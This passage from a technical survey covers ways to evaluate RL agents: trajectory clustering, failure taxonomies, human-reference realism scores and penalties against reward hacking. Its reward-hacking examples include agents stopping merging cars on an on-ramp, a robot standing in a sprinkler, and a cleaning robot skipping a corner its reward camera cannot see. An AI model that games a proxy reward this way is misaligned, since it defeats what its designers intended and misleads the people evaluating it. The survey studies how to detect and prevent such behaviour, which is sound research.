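| Groups at threshold 0.20 | 3.2 | 94 | 1,111 |
| Groups at threshold 0.30 | 3.0 | 57 | 445 |

MountainCar trajectories formed three or four groups at every threshold, which suggests that the groups are real. He et al. attribute the small number to MountainCar's simple states and few possible actions, which is plausible. In Walker2D, the lowest threshold left almost every trajectory in a group of its own. The counts alone don't show whether Walker2D has hundreds of strategies or a few gaits with many small variations.

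Another weakness of a relative threshold is that one odd rollout can change how all the others are grouped. Suppose five rollouts have peak contact forces of 1, 2, 9, 10 and 30 newtons, and the distance between two groups is the gap between their closest members. The last merge happens at a distance of 20, so a threshold of 0.10 cuts at 2 and leaves three groups: 1 and 2, 9 and 10, and 30. If the hardest contact had been 110 newtons, the cut would be at 10 and the four gentler rollouts would form a single group.

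Some researchers let a score choose the number of groups. The silhouette score of a trajectory is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. With the three groups above, the 1-newton rollout has $a=1$ and $b=8.5$, which gives a score of 0.88. Scores near 1 mean that the groups are compact and far apart.

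Khanal and colleagues try two to six groups and keep the number with the best score. The score is undefined for a single group, so with four or more failures, their procedure always reports at least two failure modes, even if the robot has only one.

### Checking what the groups mean

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the agent has distinct strategies. One check is to run it on trajectories whose strategies are known. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) does this with eight datasets, each containing trajectories from two to five policies. It scores the results by normalized mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the true policies and 0 when the two are unrelated.

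A common approach, which compresses each trajectory with a neural network and then applies k-means, scored at most 0.10 on all eight datasets. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary clustering often reflects the structure of the environment or task rather than the policy. Their method groups trajectories by the decisions in them. It trains an imitation policy on each group, moves each trajectory to the group whose policy was most likely to produce it, and repeats. It scored at least 0.92 on six of the datasets but only 0.12 and 0.02 on the other two. In one of the six, agents differed in which of four balls they collected before heading for a corner. The new method recovered the four preferences perfectly, while the common approach scored 0.

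Sometimes the same trajectories can be correctly grouped in more than one way. Suppose one trajectory turns left at a doorway, a second turns right from the same spot, and a third never reaches the doorway. A policy that always acts the same way in the same state can't have produced both the first and the second, so they belong in different groups. But it could have produced the third along with either of them, so the third fits equally well in either group.

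Clusters can also form around incidental features, such as trajectory length. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a 2023 method that traces an agent's decisions to clusters of its training trajectories. In a small grid world, they confirmed three patterns from the original work: reaching the goal in the top right corner, reaching the goal from the middle of the grid, and falling into lava. But when they used 60 trajectories, those within each cluster also had the same length. This pattern appeared with two clustering algorithms but disappeared with 250 trajectories, while the other three remained.

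Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated shared length as another meaningful pattern, one that was less clear in larger clusters. The pattern may instead have arisen because the network that encoded the trajectories partly recorded their length. Two very different routes can have the same length, so an evaluator should compare the groups on length and starting position before calling them strategies. Outside the grid world, the researchers confirmed only one of the three original patterns in the submarine game Seaquest and none in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

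Evaluators can test an interpretation more directly by changing what the agent does. Remman and Lekkas (2024) did this in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, an early study of a Mountain Car policy. The car lost a point for each step and gained 100 at the goal. They ran the policy from 100 starting states until the car reached the goal, so every run was a success. They then compressed the 64 activations from each step to 13 numbers, split the trajectories into segments and clustered the segments. This gave 42 groups, compared with 17 without the compression.

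Remman and Lekkas examined states where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. Two runs started in the same group, accelerating toward the goal, but one soon turned back for a longer run-up. They suspected the policy had misjudged this region. When they forced the car to accelerate away from the goal for only the first step, it arrived five steps sooner, and its return rose from 17 to 22. Elsewhere, forcing it toward the goal for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

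The simulation is deterministic, so these gains aren't due to chance, but each comes from a single starting state. They confirm that the policy was inefficient from those states, but not that a group of activations amounts to a belief about the car's energy. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who understood the task could have found the same faults by examining the car's behavior.

Their algorithm labels segments that fit no group as noise, and they moved these segments into the nearest group. This would be risky in a safety evaluation because it could hide rare accidents. Someone looking for such accidents should watch the segments labeled as noise first.

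### Watching the rollouts

Bauer and colleagues built a tool for inspecting groups by eye. It clusters short stretches of many rollouts and draws each cluster as a node in a graph. Arrows show how often one behavior follows another and how often each leads to success or failure. A vision-language model adds captions. Clicking on a node plays the videos of every rollout that passed through it, starting at that behavior.

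In one study, 18 participants each examined 60 rollouts of each of three real-robot tasks and chose which new demonstrations to collect. For two of the tasks, they had either the graph or an ordinary video browser. They rated the graph as taking 38% less effort than the browser, and 16 of the 18 chose it for the third task. But their decisions were about as good with either tool. At this scale, the graph was a convenience, and a careful evaluator could watch the videos instead.

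The graph can be misleading when looking for rare or unintended behavior, because it assumes that the next behavior depends only on the current one. If the earlier robot, which picks a side at random and keeps to it at both junctions, crossed a shared hallway in between, the graph would give a 25% probability to going left and then right, which the robot never does. Bauer and colleagues also offer a tree of complete sequences, which avoids this problem. By default, however, the tree hides branches that account for less than 2% of rollouts. With 60 rollouts, that hides anything the robot did only once.

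### Failure taxonomies from deployment logs

Developers often cluster failures to learn what to fix. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) does this with language models instead of numerical distances. One model writes an explanation of each failure from video frames. Another sorts the explanations into named categories several times, under differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit and flags any failure that fits none.

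They first tested the method on 100 simulated kitchen failures that experts had already sorted into eight types, and the categories it found covered all eight. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable. Another language model judged that explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of a smaller set from a real robot. A method can therefore produce sensible categories even when many of the explanations it groups are wrong.

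The driving case used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses involving human drivers, because no comparable logs from autonomous vehicles were public. The categories included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections, unsafe lane changes, and rarer cases such as poor visibility. They closely matched a US Department of Transportation list of pre-crash situations, although the models had received no labels.

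In the indoor case, a robot navigated a simulated office by camera, and Gupta and colleagues kept only the runs that ended in a collision. The collision categories included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and gaps that the robot misjudged. To test whether these were real weaknesses, the researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that matched the categories. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples came from across the environment. This is better evidence of real weaknesses than the categories' plausible names alone, because categories unrelated to the causes of the collisions would probably not have helped so much.

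### Why failure logs can't reveal bad successes

A failure log contains only the rollouts that a success test counted as failures. Suppose a kitchen robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 rollouts but knocks a glass to the floor in 45 of those successes. The log contains the 100 failures and none of those 45 rollouts. Clustering the log would miss such cases even with a better algorithm or a million more rollouts, because the success test removes them before clustering starts.

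Failure logs also leave out successful runs, so a developer can't use them alone to work out how often a robot fails in a given situation. For example, a robot might have 30 of its 100 collisions at glass doors. Its collision rate there would be 75% if it had met 40 glass doors, but 1% if it had met 3,000, in which case glass doors might not be its main weakness.

Successful runs can contain most of the variation too. *MOSS* (2026) reports 1,000 rollouts of a simulated navigation policy, of which 939 reached the goal. The successful runs took four different routes, with 188, 242, 267 and 242 runs on each. If the first route ran past a vase, the robot would pass it in 20% of its successes, and someone who looked only at the 61 failures would learn little about how often that happened.

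The analysis needs to include successful rollouts, but including them is not enough. Bauer and colleagues' graph covers both successes and failures, but it colors each behavior by how often the rollout later succeeded. If the robot usually went on to finish the task after sweeping a glass off the counter, the graph would show that behavior in green, as a successful one. The clustering might not even separate those rollouts from ones where the glass survived, since two nearly identical arm movements can leave the glass standing in one case and broken in the other. Adding the final positions of all the objects to the representation makes this difference much easier to find.

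The search by He et al. looks for episodes in which another agent earned more reward, so it can flag poor successes as well as failures. But it compares only rewards. If the reward doesn't penalize breaking a glass, the tester has to add a penalty for the search to flag it.

### Comparing agents without running them

All the methods above need rollouts from the agent under test. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) groups whole agents instead of trajectories, without running each one. It calculates the probability that each language-model agent would assign to every action in a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Agents with similar patterns of probabilities are close together on the map.

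None of the four environments in Fujikawa and colleagues' main tests gives the agent a body. ALFWorld comes closest, with household chores described in text, while the others use text games, function calls and web pages. The team used 500 recorded ALFWorld trajectories to map 100 models and predicted each model's success rate from those of its neighbors on the map. On new ALFWorld tasks, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size.

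Neighbors on the map also took similar sequences of actions, as measured by edit distance. In ALFWorld, this remained true after adjusting for success rate and model size, so the map reflected something about how the agents worked as well as how often they succeeded. In the other environments, the relationship was weak after the adjustment.

Fujikawa and colleagues note that the map can't measure differences in situations that the recorded trajectories never visit. If no recording includes a fragile object, a careful agent and a careless one could be in almost the same place on the map.

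## Comparing an agent with people or with a trusted policy

Maps, entropies and clusters describe what an agent does but give no standard for judging it. Evaluators can use the behavior of people, or of a policy they already trust, as a reference distribution and measure how far the agent's behavior is from it. This could help evaluators catch unintended strategies without listing them in advance, because a robot that has found a strange way to score well may also move in ways that no person would.

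### Human movement in a shooter game

In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) built MLMove, a bot for the team shooter Counter-Strike, and measured how closely its movement matched that of professionals. They trained a network on 123 hours of professional play on one map. The network chose each player's direction and speed and when to jump, while hand-written rules handled aiming and firing. They compared MLMove with the game's built-in bots and with a rule-based bot that a skilled player had developed over several months.

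The test used 1,430 rounds in which one team defends a planted bomb for up to 40 seconds and the other tries to defuse it. Each type of bot played both sides of every round, five times over. Durst and colleagues then calculated the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between each bot's behavior and the professionals' behavior. The rows below measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

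| Distance from professionals in | MLMove | Rule-based bot | Game's own bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Positions when killing an opponent | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survive | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Measured by map position, MLMove was 1.8 times closer to the professionals than the rule-based bot was and 1.9 times closer than the game's own bot was. Fifteen human evaluators, from novices to players with the game's highest rank, also watched videos of eight rounds, each played by the professionals and by all three bots. They ranked the professionals as most human, followed by the bots in the same order: MLMove, the rule-based bot and the game's own bot. MLMove's overall rating was 16% higher than the rule-based bot's and 59% higher than the game's own bot's.

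But the bot that the evaluators found least human had survival times that were by far the closest to those of people. Someone who measured only survival would have ranked it as the most human. The position distances also barely differ between the two weaker bots, although the evaluators saw a clear difference between them.

MLMove's own survival times differed from those of human players because its players too often stayed alive for the full 40 seconds. Durst and colleagues attribute this to a cautious style of play in the training recordings that was missing from the test rounds. The recordings came from the full game, while the test rounds came only from situations that matched a shorter practice mode. MLMove was therefore trained on slightly different human play from the play it was tested against.

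The MLMove evaluation also included counts of events that players would recognize, such as a defender giving up high ground. MLMove made both of the counted mistakes far less often than the other bots did. Such counts require an expert to mark the relevant areas of the map, but they are easier to act on than a distance of 8.2 because a developer can see which behavior needs to change.

For an agent that works with people, the relevant comparison may be with how two people work together. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 participants herd virtual cows with an artificial partner and compared these pairs with pairs of humans. All the artificial partners moved by the same equations and differed only in how they chose which cow to chase. A partner that followed simple rules came closest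 to human coordination, followed by one trained by reinforcement learning alongside the rule-based partner, then one trained only with copies of itself. The rule-based partner had an advantage because researchers had derived its rules from human choices in the same kind of game.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic, which is useful only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that the self-driving car company Waymo runs for models of such traffic. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior. A low collision rate alone does not show realism, because a car that never moves also avoids collisions.

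Each scenario is a recording of about nine seconds of real traffic. The scoring has five steps:

1. The model receives a map and the first 1.1 seconds of recorded motion, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. It simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times. It moves every road user in steps of 0.1 seconds and takes in the updated scene after each step.
3. The evaluation software calculates nine measurements. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interactions: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision. The other two are distance to the edge of the road and departures from the road.
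4. For each measurement, the software builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures. It then finds the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value. This share is the likelihood that the model gave to what really happened.
5. The software averages the likelihoods over time and combines the nine results into one score, in which collisions and road departures count twice as much as the other measurements.

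If $q_t$ is the likelihood of the recorded value at step $t$, the result for one measurement over $T$ steps is

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\right).$$

This is a geometric mean, so a few badly predicted steps reduce it sharply. For example, likelihoods of 0.25 and 0.01 at two steps give 0.05, whereas their ordinary average is 0.13.

A perfect model would score below 1. Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the recorded future, which scored 0.722 because the histograms don't record when things happen. If a car speeds up steadily from a standstill, its speeds fall into many bins, each containing only a small share of them. The best entry in the 2023 competition scored 0.645, and a model in which everything kept moving at its initial speed and heading scored 0.287.

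The score also rewards variety. One model scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it produced 32 different ones. That makes sense for traffic, since a driver at a junction might reasonably turn or go straight on, and a model that always predicts a turn misses the drivers who go straight.

Some of the nine measurements hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. On time to collision, a model that placed road users at random scored 0.734, and the copied recording scored 0.881. A total score can therefore be fairly high even when most of the behavior is wrong.

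### Realistic drivers and safe drivers

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the Waymo score to agents that had to drive to a destination. They trained the agents by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a scene. An agent earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. In an "anchored" version, training also penalized differences from a small network trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They compared the agents with SMART, a model trained to imitate Waymo's whole training set, about 52 days of driving.

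These are the results on scenarios that the agents had not seen in training. For everything except realism, the agent controlled one car while all the other road users followed their recorded paths:

| | SMART | Anchored self-play | Self-play without human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Reached destination without a collision or leaving the road | 65.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
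| Collisions, at fault | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Collisions, all | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Left the road | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The challenge's scoring has changed since 2023, so the 0.722 of the copied recording is not a ceiling for these scores.

SMART had the highest realism score, but compared with the anchored agent, it completed far fewer trips and caused more than twice as many collisions. The comparison of completed trips may favor the self-play agents, which were given their destination as an input and rewarded for reaching it. In the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths, however, at-fault collision rates were nearly equal, at 2.7% for SMART and 2.6% for the anchored agent.

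The two self-play agents are a better argument for using human references. Their success rates were almost the same, 96.7% and 96.8%, but their realism scores differed. The agent trained without human data rushed to its destination, so its episodes averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for the agent trained with human data. Its crashes were also more severe, with 23.3% of its at-fault collisions changing its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for an anchored agent. The realism score reflected a dangerous difference that the success rate did not, but identifying that difference required the speed and collision data.

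Recorded traffic is an imperfect test for both kinds of agent because the other cars cannot react. They may hit the agent from behind when it drives more slowly than the person in the recording did. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions separately.

### What driving logs get wrong

A human reference is less reliable when the recording leaves out what people were reacting to. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* that driving logs come from the sensors of a single car. Another car may brake for an obstacle that those sensors can't see, so the log records the stop but not its cause. A model that imitates the log can learn to stop for no reason.

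In one example, a recorded car slows down and disappears from the log after about four seconds. An imitation model called CAT-K kept slowing the car until it stopped in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, the paper's own method, the car kept moving. The Waymo evaluator scored the pointless stop 0.612 and the sensible driving 0.510.

CRAFT adds a second network that rates each action the traffic model is considering and makes poorly rated actions less likely. To judge it, Wang and colleagues supplemented the Waymo score with measurements over all moving road users. They compared the overall distributions of speed, turning speed and distance to the nearest road user with those in the recordings, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also counted the scenes that contained at least one abnormal event:

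| | Recorded traffic | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance in speed (× 100) | 0 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Distance in turning speed (× 100) | 0 | 2.96 | 2.20 |
| Distance in gap to nearest road user (× 100) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a vehicle off the road | 14.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Scenes with a traffic-light violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |

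The recordings contain many abnormal events. They show a collision in one of every 19 nine-second clips, which is far more often than real drivers crash, so most of these collisions are probably errors in the estimated size or position of vehicles. The violations include waiting at a green light as well as running a red one. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's rates with those of the recordings rather than with zero.

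CRAFT improved every row except the gap to the nearest road user, but its Waymo score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the score rewarding a close match to the log, even where the log is misleading. Their example shows that this can happen, but the score also rewards variety, and CRAFT seems to have removed much of it. Before CRAFT, CAT-K's simulated paths were on average 3.88 meters from the recorded ones, and the best of the 32 futures was 1.99 meters away. With CRAFT, the average was 3.55 meters and the best was 3.34. The best was so close to the average that the 32 futures must have been nearly alike.

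The measurements over all road users can't detect this loss because they pool every scene. Suppose traffic moves at 5 meters per second in one scene and 15 in another. A model that swapped the two speeds would match the pooled distribution but be wrong in both scenes. The Waymo score would detect the swap because it compares each scene with its own recording. The rates of abnormal events have a weakness too. Wang and colleagues trained CRAFT's rating network on automatic labels for collisions, road departures and traffic-light violations, so we would expect these events to become rarer.

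### Flagging policies that differ from a trusted one

Many tasks have no human recordings, but developers may have an older or smaller policy whose behavior they have checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used such policies to look for reward hacking. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and evaluated them with a "true" reward that was not used in training.

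In one task, a policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy favors a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged normally, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp, which meant the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars made no progress.

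Pan and colleagues turned this and four similar tasks into a benchmark called Polynomaly. For each task, a detector receives one trusted policy and 10 to 23 unknown ones, and must flag those with a poor true reward. One of the researchers labeled each policy as acceptable or problematic and left out the ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic. At each pause, they calculate how likely each policy is to take each action in the current state, and measure the distance between the two distributions. The policy's anomaly score is either the mean of these distances or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

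The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, a measure known as AUROC. Guessing would give 50%:

| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
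| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19 policy, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The two that use the mean did so on the blocked on-ramp, the clearest case of reward hacking in the set. This may be because a mean gives a harmless difference at every step more weight than one harmful difference at a critical moment. The detector that uses the range did better on that task and on the COVID-19 task, but worse on the other three. An evaluator would have to choose a detector before knowing which kind of flaw to expect.

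The samples are also small. The on-ramp task has 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies, which makes 112 pairs to compare, and the first detector ordered 59 of them correctly. Another weakness is that the detectors consult the trusted policy in states the unknown policy has reached. If the trusted policy would never have gone there, nobody has checked what it does there.

### Defining reward hacking by a base policy

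Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed is a proxy for short commutes in this sense because speeds are higher when ordinary traffic flows well.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This definition excludes two cases that few people would call hacking. One is a policy that does badly because it maximizes the opposite of the true reward, which was never a reasonable proxy. The other is a mediocre policy that still does better than the base policy.

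To state their theorem, let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Their correlation $r$ is the average of $\tilde z z$ under that policy. Let $\tilde g$ and $g$ be the amounts by which a new policy $\pi$ raises the average of each. Then

$$g\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

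where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared distance between the two state-action occupancy measures, with the base policy as the reference.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part that doesn't: $\tilde z=r z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$, where $e$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and, like $z$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving to the new policy changes the average of $\tilde z$ by $r g$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the change in the average of $e$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change in occupancy of size $\chi^2$ can raise the average of $e$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so $e$ adds at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's improvement. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's improvement and dividing by $r$ gives the guaranteed improvement in true reward.

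Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If the chi-squared distance is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8$, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the distance is 4, the same proxy gain gives a bound of −1, so the true reward could fall by as much as one standard deviation.

The guarantee is hard to obtain when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward. The proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, again by Cauchy-Schwarz. With a correlation of 0.8, a policy must achieve more than 60% of that maximum for the bound to be positive, and with a correlation of 0.3 it must achieve more than 95%. The designer also has to know the correlation, which requires some information about the true reward. If the new policy ever does something the base policy never does, the distance is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

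### Comparing occupancy instead of actions

The theorem uses occupancy measures, whereas Polynomaly's detectors compare actions. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin pump, whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the shortfalls add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often each glucose level occurs reveals the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action differences fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward in general.

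Occupancy is harder to calculate because it depends on everything that happens during a rollout. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The more strongly this network's output indicates that a state and action came from the new policy, the larger the penalty. Their algorithm, ORPO, alternates between training this network and training the policy.

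They tested the penalties on four tasks, three of them from Pan and colleagues' work. In the fourth, a robot in a small grid world waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with higher (less negative) values being better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
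| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −54.7 | −10.68 | 9.07 |
| Proxy, penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

All the penalties in the table use the chi-squared distance. Without a penalty, the policies hacked the proxy in every task. Penalizing state-action occupancy worked better than penalizing actions in all four tasks, and the gap was largest for insulin, where the action penalty did not improve on the base policy.

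In traffic, the penalty on state occupancy alone did worse than the action penalty and barely improved on the base policy. Position and speed data without actions may therefore be a poor basis for comparing some policies. The results also varied between runs. When the distance was instead the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the state-occupancy penalty had a median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have performed very badly.

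For each penalty, the table reports the weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose this weight would have less need for a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action penalties did, so the designer can choose the weight less precisely but still has to choose one.

### When no weight separates the policies

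A penalty can fail however carefully the designer chooses its weight. Training with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ ranks policies by their proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times their distance $D$ from the reference. For the intended policy to rank above a hacking policy that earns more proxy reward, the weight must satisfy

$$\lambda\,(D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{intended}})>\tilde J_{\text{hack}}-\tilde J_{\text{intended}},$$

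where $\tilde J$ is the proxy reward. The right side is positive. If the hacking policy is at least as close to the reference as the intended one, the left side is zero or negative for every possible weight, and no choice of $\lambda$ can help.

This could easily happen with a cleaning robot. Suppose the trusted policy mops every room in a fixed order, and the reward comes from a camera that can't see one corner. A hacking policy keeps that order but skips the corner, which changes the occupancy measure by 2%. The intended improvement is to clean the dirtiest rooms first and go over them twice, which changes it by 30%. If skipping the corner saves enough time for the hacking policy to earn slightly more reward than the intended improvement, the hacking policy will score higher at every penalty weight.

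An evaluator who only wants to rank finished policies for inspection has the same problem, because distance measures difference, not harm. The robot that improved its cleaning would rank first, and the one that skips a corner might never be inspected. Recording the dirt left in each room would distinguish the two robots.

A mediocre reference also limits how much a policy can improve while staying close to it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic task, training on the true reward raised the result from −12.26 to −2.65. The state-occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a sixth of that improvement. In traffic, where the base policy was much closer to the best result, the state-action penalty achieved more than four fifths of the corresponding improvement.

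## Side effects and rough handling inside successful episodes

A policy can stay close to a trusted reference and still break things, so evaluators who care about damage need to record it directly. One approach compares the state of the world with what it would otherwise have been. Another checks how the robot moved and how hard it touched things during the episode. Both work on successful episodes as well as failed ones.

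### Choosing a baseline

To measure a side effect, an evaluator needs a baseline state of the world to compare with the actual result. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) discusses three candidates. Suppose a robot has to switch off a stove before a pot boils over. It does so but knocks over a glass on the way, while an ice cube melts on the counter.

The starting-state baseline compares the kitchen at the end with the kitchen at the beginning. It detects the fallen glass, but it also attributes the melted ice to the robot.

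The inaction baseline compares the kitchen with a copy in which the robot never moved. The ice melts in both, so it no longer counts as a difference. But the pot has boiled over in the copy, so the clean stove now counts as one. If designers penalized such differences during training, the robot could lower its penalty by switching the stove back on after collecting its reward.

The step-wise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It works for robots that run continuously, but doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. In Wainwright and Eckersley's example, an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

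### SafeLife

SafeLife tests agents in grid worlds. An agent earns points by building patterns of dots in marked places or by removing red dots. The dots follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which the eight neighbors of each cell determine whether it lives or dies, so one careless change can spread across the board. The board also contains green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward, and SafeLife measures whether the agent leaves them alone without being instructed to.

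For testing, Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects against an inaction baseline. Some levels create new dots at random, so a level could end up in many different states without the agent. They run each level once with the agent and once without it, sample 1,000 states after each run, and calculate how often each type of cell occupied each position. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. Moving a dot by $n$ cells adds $\tanh(n/5)$ to the score, which is 0.20 for one cell and 0.76 for five, and destroying it adds 1.

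In agents trained on reward alone, side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents became more efficient but no safer.

They also trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards that don't change by themselves, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable balance between performance and safety, though safety was still poor. On boards with random growth, the penalty made agents more destructive toward the growing patterns. Wiping out new dots brought the board closer to its starting state, as refreezing the ice would in the kitchen example.

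### Disturbed objects in household scenes

In most household simulators, nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so the starting state is a reasonable baseline for measuring side effects. ManipulaTHOR, a 2021 benchmark in which a robot with an arm moves objects around simulated rooms, reports both the ordinary success rate and the rate of successes in which the robot disturbed no other object.

More recently, *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) tested AI agents that direct a simulated human body through 75 household tasks. It counted collisions and the number of non-target objects that ended up more than 5 cm from where they started. Of three existing agents adapted for comparison, the most successful completed 26.7% of tasks, with averages of 105 collisions and 2.4 disturbed objects. The least successful completed 6.7%, with averages of 11.9 collisions and 1.0 disturbed objects. These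 averages include failed episodes and don't adjust for how much each agent moved, so the most successful agent may have had more chances to collide with things.

Comparing object positions at the start and end of an episode misses rough handling that ends with everything back in place, such as dropping a cup and putting it back. Detecting this requires measurements from the whole trajectory.

### Path length and jerk in RoboEval

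Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, measure how a robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. Their benchmark has eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots and more than 3,000 human demonstrations. If $x_t$ is the position of the gripper at step $t$ of a rollout with $T$ steps, its path length is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert .$$

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If $a_t$ is the gripper's acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the average jerk is

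$$\text{jerk}=\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\frac{\lVert a_{t+1}-a_t\rVert}{\Delta t},\qquad a_t=\frac{x_{t+2}-2x_{t+1}+x_t}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

The calculation divides by the time step three times, which makes jerk very sensitive to small, quick movements. At 20 steps per second, a stationary gripper that twitches by 1 mm for a single step registers jerks of 8, 24, 24 and 8 m/s³. Following the same path twice as fast also multiplies the jerk by eight.

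In the Pack Box task, the VLA π0.5 and a smaller policy called ACT had success rates too close to separate, but they moved very differently. The human figures come from successful demonstrations only:

| Pack Box | π0.5 | ACT | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 27.6 | 6.8 | 28.2 |
| Path length (m) | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Collisions with surroundings | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
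| Collisions between robot parts | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
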